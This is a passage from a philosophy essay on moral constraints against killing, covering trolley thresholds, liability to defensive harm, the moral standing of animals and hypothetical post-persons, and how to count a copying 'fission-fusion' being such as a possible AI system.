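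Shaver, in *Character and the Trolley*, objects that a person may be permitted to do something even if he cannot decently think himself entitled to do it. He imagines someone who would not accept even a blackened toenail to save five lives. If we may impose on others only the costs we are *willing* to bear ourselves, this person may not blacken anyone else's toenail either, and the five must die because he is selfish. This problem does not arise if we may impose the costs we would be *required* to bear. He would be required to accept a blackened toenail to save five lives, so he may also impose that cost on somebody else.

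Shaver also suggests that Thomson could have argued more simply that the bystander may not turn the trolley because the worker has not consented. Her third track would then add nothing to the argument. Most people approve of turning the trolley even though they already know that the worker has not consented.

Thomson's principle explains something that the means principle leaves out. Dudley used Parker, but he also made Parker bear a loss that Dudley was not offering to bear himself. The principle is less convincing as a ban on turning the trolley, because a limit on what morality can demand of me does not necessarily determine what I may do to prevent five deaths. It also becomes weaker as the numbers rise. If I would be morally required to give my life to save a million people, I may send the trolley towards the worker to save them.

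### When enough is at stake

Many people who would not kill one person to save five think that killing one could be justified to save a million. On this view, constraints are strong but can be overridden when enough good is at stake. For example, if killing an innocent person is justified only when it saves at least a hundred lives, the surgeon may not kill one person to save five patients, but could kill one to save a city.

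Any particular figure is hard to justify. If the figure is a hundred, we must let ninety-nine people die but may kill to save a hundred, so the ninety-nine would be safer if one more person fell into danger with them. We could say that the boundary is vague, as people do about moral standing. That makes the change more gradual, but it still doesn't explain why the change happens around a hundred and not around ten thousand.

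No single figure could cover every case, because breaking someone's finger to save a life needs much less justification than killing them, and killing two people presumably needs more than killing one. It might help to think of a constraint as giving extra weight to the harm we would do. If killing one person counts as a hundred deaths, killing two counts as two hundred. We would then need to defend only the weight of a hundred, rather than a separate figure for each case.

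A further question is whether a person may give extra weight to her own life when deciding whether to kill. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes someone who may count her own life as ten. If a stranger would need to save a hundred people to justify a killing, she might need to save only about ninety, including herself. Many philosophers hold instead that the benefit to oneself can never make it right to kill. They need to explain why our own interests can excuse us from helping people but not from harming them. One possible answer is that when I refuse to help, I keep what is mine, whereas the surgeon takes what belongs to the visitor.

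An absolutist doesn't have to say how many lives would justify breaking a constraint, because she thinks constraints never give way. Few people can accept that when they imagine a large enough disaster. Even the German judges left open the related question of whether citizens might have to sacrifice their lives to save the whole legal order from destruction, since a hijacked aircraft does not threaten that. It seems reasonable to believe that two lives are too few and a million are enough without knowing where the threshold is. But Coleridge's warning applies especially to anyone who holds this middle view, since she may be tempted to set the threshold just below the number of people she wants to save.

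### Losing protection through one's own acts

In the cases so far, none of the victims did anything to cause the danger. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), Jeff McMahan distinguishes killing for the greater good from killing someone whose actions have made harming him easier to justify. If Carl's neighbour had seen him coming and knocked him down the stairs to save herself, she would not have wronged him, even if he had broken both hips and she would otherwise have broken only one.

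On McMahan's later account, Carl is liable to defensive harm because he is morally responsible for an unjust threat. The harm must still be proportionate to what he threatens and necessary to stop him, so his neighbour may not push him if she can shut her door instead. Nor may she push him the next day, when there is no longer anything to prevent, because being liable to defensive harm is not the same as deserving punishment.

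The German judges reasoned in much the same way about hijackers. They held that the state could constitutionally kill people who intend to use an aircraft as a weapon, if nobody else is on board and the right authorities give the order. The hijackers can save themselves at any moment by landing. Holding them to the consequences of their own free choices treats them as responsible people, not as objects. They are also responsible for the authorities' uncertainty about their intentions, because they can show that they are harmless by turning back.

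On McMahan's account, a person can be liable without being to blame. He imagines a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control in a freak accident and heads for a pedestrian. The driver chose to drive, knowing that driving carries a small risk to others. The pedestrian has endangered no one. If one of them must die, McMahan thinks it should be the driver, so the pedestrian may kill him in self-defence. That seems harsh, particularly if the pedestrian drove to work the day before. But if someone must suffer for bad luck, the driver's choice is at least some reason for it to be him.

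A being with no capacity for responsibility cannot be liable at all. Suppose a two-year-old finds a loaded pistol and points it at a visitor, thinking it is a toy. The visitor can stop her in time only by throwing a heavy lamp, which would probably kill her. McMahan's account implies that she keeps all her protection, and that killing her is as hard to justify as killing a bystander.

Many people would still let the visitor throw the lamp. Thomson held that he may, because anyone who is about to kill you without justification loses the right not to be killed, whether or not they are responsible. But it is hard to believe that a child could lose such an important right by picking up a toy. Others think that she keeps her right, but that it is outweighed by the visitor's permission to care especially about his own life. On that view, a neighbour watching through the window would have no such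 permission to kill the child for him, because the neighbour's own life is not at stake.

The child's innocence should at least affect what the visitor must risk for her sake. If he could dive for the door and probably escape with a bullet in the leg, he ought to do that rather than throw the lamp. He would not owe Carl the same sacrifice if Carl were holding the pistol and meant to use it.

A guard dog that attacks a postman is no more responsible than the child, so it is not liable either. Most people would let the postman kill the dog if he had to, and would hesitate far less than over the child. If McMahan is right, that difference would have to come from the dog's moral standing rather than from anything the dog has done.

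## Whether beings of higher standing may sacrifice those of lower standing

If a guard dog's lower standing makes it easier to justify killing the dog in self-defence, it may also make it easier to justify killing a dog to benefit others. Most people seem to think so. They would not let a surgeon kill a healthy visitor for his organs, but McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, observes that most would let a surgeon kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human adult.

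In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick summed up this attitude as "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". Under this rule, nobody may sacrifice one person for the benefit of others. Animals' pleasures and pains count too, but anyone may harm an animal if the benefit to people or other animals is greater than the loss. A farmer may not torment a pig for no reason, but he may kill one pig to save two. Nozick did not fully endorse the rule and suspected that it gave animals too little protection.

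In the same book Nozick imagined a utility monster, which gains far more from whatever it consumes than anyone else loses by giving it up. If the monster gains ten units of welfare for every unit we lose, a utilitarian has to let it have everything, including us. This is true even if its standing is no higher than ours, because a unit of its welfare counts the same as a unit of ours and it has more to gain. Constraints would protect people from the monster, but nothing similar protects animals on Nozick's formula. If people gained more from eating a pig than the pig lost by dying, they would be in the monster's position toward the pig.

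### What people accept

Philosophers often treat Nozick's formula as common sense. *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?* (Caviola, Kahane and colleagues, 2020) reports ten studies, with 4,662 participants, that tested whether it is. In one of them, 905 Americans read about a virus that would kill a hundred individuals unless researchers found a vaccine by fatally infecting ten healthy ones. All the individuals belonged to the same species, and each participant read about only one species. Participants rated the act from 1 (absolutely morally wrong) to 7 (absolutely morally right).

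| Species | Average rating | Said it would never be right, however many it saved |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2.85 | 65% |
| Dogs | 4.35 | 36% |
| Squirrels | 4.56 | 39% |
| Pigs | 4.85 | 25% |

People were much readier to sacrifice animals than humans, but they were not utilitarians about animals. A utilitarian would kill ten pigs to save a hundred, yet the average rating was below 5, and a quarter of those asked would not do it however many pigs it saved. The average may be low partly because some people avoid the ends of a scale. But when 557 people answered similar questions in another study, the average was 4.70 for dogs and pigs and 5.83 for destroying ten paintings or chairs to save a hundred, so they gave animals more protection than objects.

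People are more willing to sacrifice some pigs to save more pigs than to do the same with humans. They may care less about harming pigs, or they may care more about how many survive. To separate these explanations, Caviola and colleagues added dilemmas in which the harmful act would kill more than it saved. People were much less reluctant to harm pigs than humans, but their wish to save as many as possible did not differ significantly between the two.

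The pattern also appeared when people thought their choices had consequences. The researchers told 200 students in Oxford about a planned experiment that would cause pain to fifty infants, or fifty young pigs, to help thousands of others of the same species. The students could help a campaign against it by writing down arguments. Thirty-eight per cent did so for the infants and 19 per cent for the pigs. They also gave the campaign an average of 52p of their £3 payment for the infants and 21p for the pigs. Both the experiment and the campaign were fictional.

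These findings don't establish what anyone may do to a pig. A survey of slaveholders would have found that they accepted only weak constraints against harming slaves, but that would not have made the harm permissible. There is also reason to doubt these particular judgements. Dogs and pigs have similar mental abilities, and the most likely reason Americans protect pigs less is that they eat them. In another study, people thought it worse to kill ten patients in a permanent vegetative state to save a hundred such patients than to kill ten puppies to save a hundred puppies, although they knew the patients would never feel anything again and said they would find it more unpleasant to harm the puppies. Some may have been thinking of who the patients used to be, but many seem to have given weight to species alone, which McMahan's Superchimps example shows is hard to defend.

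The studies do weaken one argument for Nozick's formula, which is that most people already believe it.

### Weaker constraints for animals

Shelly Kagan's alternative is closer to what the participants believed. He thinks that even a little autonomy brings some rights, so he would extend constraints to animals too, but it would take less good to outweigh an animal's rights than a person's.

An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from Nozick's formula. Suppose that a pig's death is a loss of 10 units. A view like Kagan's might allow killing a pig only if the benefit is more than 10 times the loss, and killing a person only if the benefit is more than 1,000 times the loss. Killing the pig must then produce a benefit of more than 100 units, whereas Nozick's formula requires only more than 10.

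| What killing one pig achieves | Benefit | Nozick's formula | A view like Kagan's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 meals with pork | 12 | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Two other pigs live | 20 | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Eleven other pigs live | 110 | Allowed | Allowed |
| One person lives | 1,000 | Allowed | Allowed |

When one pig is sacrificed to save other pigs, the low value of a pig's life makes no difference, because it reduces the loss and the benefit in the same proportion. Only the strength of the constraint against sacrificing the pig matters. Caviola and colleagues could therefore learn a lot about this constraint by keeping the species the same on both sides.

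On the same numbers, killing a person requires a benefit of more than a million units, so it would be justified if it saved more than 100,000 pigs. When Caviola and colleagues asked 142 people about killing ten humans to save pigs, 84 per cent said that it would be wrong however many pigs it saved. Someone who agrees with this majority could say that pigs' claims never add up to outweigh a person's, but they would then need to explain why not, if the claims of enough people can.

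It is also hard to say why a pig's life should be worth a hundredth of a person's rather than a tenth. On Floris and Timmer's moderate discontinuity view, large differences like this are acceptable only between beings with very different capacities.

### Beings above us

If persons have stronger protection than pigs, other beings could have stronger protection than persons. Nozick imagined visitors from another planet who go through all our stages of moral development as children and say they then go through fourteen more. They cannot explain the later stages to us, but they claim that they are permitted to sacrifice us for their own well-being.

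McMahan calls such beings supra-persons. Their minds surpass ours by more than ours surpass those of the cleverest animals, and they live longer and can have much better lives. Suppose we agreed that killing one innocent person is permissible only if it would save about a thousand others from being murdered. McMahan finds it fairly plausible that saving 900 supra-persons might be enough to justify killing one of us. He also thinks we might have to save 1,100 of us, or even 2,000, to justify killing one supra-person.

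Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* (2012), thinks we would have far more to fear from these differences than being sacrificed in terrible emergencies. He calls the higher beings post-persons and asks what they could do to us to gain benefits, as well as to prevent disasters. We don't perform fatal experiments on people, however much we might learn, but we do perform them on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. Post-persons descended from human beings might have diseases of their own, and we would be their closest relatives. Agar assumes that post-persons would never treat us wrongly, but he worries that they might be *right* to sacrifice us. He concludes that we should not create them, since we have no obligation to do so and their needs would come before ours if we did.

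It is hard to imagine what would give a being this higher standing, and Agar thinks we should expect this difficulty. To understand a proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem properly, you must be able to work through its main steps. Similarly, if we properly understood the reasoning that makes someone a post-person, we could do it ourselves and would be post-persons too. He argues that such a standing probably exists because we already know of three levels (rocks, sentient animals and persons) and there is no limit to how much practical reasoning could improve. If post-persons sincerely told us that they had a higher standing, he thinks we should believe them, much as he accepts on mathematicians' authority that 0.999... equals 1.

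This argument is weak. A rock has no standing, so there are only two levels to extrapolate from. Mathematicians have nothing to gain from persuading Agar that 0.999... equals 1, whereas post-persons would gain the use of our bodies. Even if post-persons are sincere, Lord Coleridge's worry about who should decide that a killing is necessary applies to them as much as it did to Dudley.

Agar also relies on the claim that we may sacrifice monkeys for our benefit. *Medical Research on Animals and the Question of Moral Standing* denies this, arguing on Kantian grounds that painful, invasive or fatal experiments on animals are wrong. If that is right, our treatment of monkeys is no evidence of what post-persons would be entitled to do to us.

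Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, finds a related problem. Human beings have left monkeys worse off, and Agar infers that post-persons would do the same to us. But Agar assumes that post-persons would never mistreat us, whereas people often mistreat monkeys. Post-persons might have to compensate us for any harm they did. To compare the cases properly, we would need to know how monkeys would fare among people who always treated them as they should, which nobody has observed.

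Douglas adds that it might be right to create post-persons even if doing so made us worse off. Suppose you could add human beings to a world that contained only other animals. The animals would be worse off, but many of the people would have rich and fulfilling lives, and it is not obvious that you should leave them out. This is a reasonable objection to Agar's conclusion, though it does not remove the harm to anyone whom the post-persons would be entitled to sacrifice.

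### Whether equality has a second threshold

Agar was responding to Allen Buchanan, who had argued in 2009 that no amount of enhancement would raise a person's standing. Buchanan thinks standing depends on whether a being can take part in mutual accountability, which means giving others justifications and demanding justifications from them. In his view, someone who does this very well has the same standing as someone who does it badly. If we made a person much better at it, Buchanan says, we would have "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being with a higher moral status".

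Buchanan's view resembles Rawls's circle, in which every point is equally inside. Douglas's distinction between two kinds of threshold explains how this view might be wrong. Above a strong threshold, no improvement changes a being's standing, while above a weak one, moderate improvements don't change it but enormous ones might. Agar compares weak thresholds to the placement test at a language school. Two students in the intermediate Spanish class may differ a good deal in ability, but a student who improves enough will move up to the advanced class. Similarly, human beings could all have equal standing despite their differences, while post-persons have higher standing.

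David DeGrazia also challenged Buchanan in 2012. He argued that genetic enhancement could produce beings so superior to us that we could aptly call them post-persons, and that their moral standing relative to ours would depend partly on the basis of moral standing. Someone who bases standing on respect for moral agents can easily regard post-persons as our equals. This is harder for someone who bases standing on interests, if post-persons have much richer interests than we do. But richer interests might only mean that post-persons have more to lose, which alone wouldn't give them higher standing.

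McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about improvements to capacities we already have, but thinks that entirely new capacities might make a difference. His supra-persons might be able to feel another being's experiences directly while also reflecting on them from their own point of view. That would be better than empathy, which many philosophers think moral agents need. Still, it is unclear why being a better moral agent would give someone more protection, since we do not think it takes more to justify killing an unusually kind person than killing anyone else.

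Weak thresholds show that a higher standing is possible, but they give us no reason to think that anyone could have it. On Buchanan's account, we would also keep our ability to ask others to justify what they are doing, undiminished, if post-persons arrived. A monkey in a laboratory cannot ask this of the researcher, but we could ask it of a post-person, who would understand the question.

Agar considers a reply of this kind and allows that persons might be protected because of their capacity for practical reason, which they would not lose. But he thinks it more likely that they are protected because they have the highest standing of anyone involved. On that view, we would lose our protection when post-persons arrived, although nothing about us had changed. This is as odd as saying that an ordinary chimpanzee would gain the standing of a person because the Superchimps outnumbered her kind.

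Buchanan's threshold would protect us from beings above us, but it doesn't protect the animals below it. One could combine it with Kagan's weaker constraints, so that everyone capable of mutual accountability is equal and animals still have some protection. The combination is attractive, but many human beings would fall below the threshold.

### What follows for people with severe cognitive disabilities

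McMahan discusses human beings who are conscious but whose mental capacities and potential are no higher than those of the most advanced animals. Such a person cannot take part in mutual accountability. Yet hardly anyone thinks a surgeon may take her organs to save other people, even if her capacities were lower than a chimpanzee's. When Caviola and colleagues told people that the patients in their vaccine story were less intelligent than chimpanzees, people still thought it worse to sacrifice the patients than chimpanzees.

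Supra-persons make this attitude harder to explain. If they would be only our equals, even an enormous difference in mental capacity need not affect standing. This supports the view that people with severe cognitive disabilities are our equals too. But it also means that supra-persons would have no higher standing than those people, although the mental gap between them would be more than twice as large as the gap between us and the cleverest animals. If we think instead that killing a supra-person would take more justification than killing one of us, we seem to accept that standing depends on mental capacity, and it is then hard to explain why beings with less mental capacity than ours should not have lower standing.

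McMahan admits that these speculations prove nothing, but he distrusts the convenient belief that there is only one threshold, with all human beings and supra-persons above it and all animals below.

Someone who is sure that sacrificing a severely disabled person would be wrong can use that as a reason to protect animals with similar capacities. McMahan applies this reasoning to meat. He thinks a meal with meat is only trivially more pleasant than one without, and that people who campaign for the rights of the severely disabled ought to accept the inconvenience of being vegetarian. Protecting the animals too removes the inconsistency of treating the two groups differently, without putting any human being at risk, but it doesn't explain why sacrificing any of these beings is so hard to justify.

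McMahan finds a similar puzzle about raising a being's capacities. Most people think there is a strong reason, for a fetus's own sake, to give it treatment that would prevent a severe cognitive disability. But a fetus has almost no psychological connection to the adult it will become, so McMahan thinks its own interest in the treatment is weak. He suggests that the strong reason is impersonal, because the world is better if it contains a life with greater capacities. This also seems to be a reason to enhance animals, however, and he leaves the problem unsolved. Even if he is right that such a life makes the world better, the being who lives it does not necessarily have stronger claims against everyone else.

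### Beings that nobody can count

Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superhuman Moral Standing* (2026), describes three ways a being might matter more than a human. It might have vastly more of something we already value, such as happiness or rationality. It might have a capacity we can't conceive of, as a sea turtle can't conceive of cryptocurrency. Or it might be unclear how many beings it is.

Schwitzgebel sees that human equality is a problem for the idea that having more of some capacity raises a being's standing. We don't give people extra consideration for feeling joy and misery more keenly or reasoning better than others. To have higher standing, a superhuman would therefore need so much more of the capacity that it differed from us in kind. Otherwise it would only have more at stake than we do. He thinks an unknown capacity that raises standing is harder to rule out if standing has several grounds,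 because we have no reason to assume that humans possess them all. But we have no reason to give way to a being merely because it might have such a capacity.

Schwitzgebel's third case is a "fission-fusion monster", perhaps a future AI system, that can split into a hundred copies and later merge again. This case does not depend on anyone having greater abilities. If one person counts as one, it is unclear whether the monster should count as one, a hundred or something in between. Schwitzgebel suggests that the answer may depend on the purpose of the count.

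Suppose that the monster can feel pain and splits into a hundred copies at noon. If a fire burns all the copies at one o'clock, there are a hundred pains, even if the copies merge at two. But if the fire painlessly destroys one copy, the monster may lose only an hour of that copy's memories. It seems right to count the copies as a hundred beings when weighing their pain, but that number seems much too high when weighing the death of one copy. The answer would change again if the copies had lived apart for thirty years and no longer wanted to merge.

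We might therefore have to rescue the copies before we rescued a single human being. That would not entitle the monster to kill someone to save its copies. A hundred ordinary patients may not take a healthy visitor's organs, and the monster's copies would have no better claim to them. At most, their number might count toward a threshold at which killing one to save many becomes permissible, and a being that could multiply at will should not be able to reach that threshold just by splitting.

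### Stronger claims and heavier duties

A more capable being can have more to lose. If a post-person would live for a thousand happy years and you would live for forty, a rescuer who can save only one of you may have a reason to choose the post-person. McMahan suggests that it might also be wrong to kill a post-person in some emergencies in which killing one of us would be permissible. But having more to lose, or stronger protection against being killed, does not entitle the post-person to use you.

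The case for heavier duties is stronger. Jonas thought that power over others brings responsibility for them, and a post-person would have a great deal of power over us. It would also have fewer excuses, because it could foresee harms that we would miss and, if it could feel other beings' experiences directly, it could not claim not to have noticed our fear. It would have the same duty as we do not to sacrifice others, but would find it harder to claim that it had met the conditions for an exception.

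One of those conditions is necessity. Dudley could at least say that he had nothing else to eat. A being much cleverer than we are might cure its diseases by simulating them, or by growing tissue that belonged to nobody, so it could seldom truthfully say that it needed us. Agar would answer that a cleverer being might also find purposes that only we could serve. That is possible, but the being would not necessarily need to achieve those purposes.

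The same reasoning applies to how we treat animals. Our intelligence lets us understand that a monkey in a laboratory is frightened and look for ways to avoid using it. If a researcher could test a drug just as well on cells in a dish, her greater intelligence doesn't justify using the monkey, and it is part of the reason she has an alternative.
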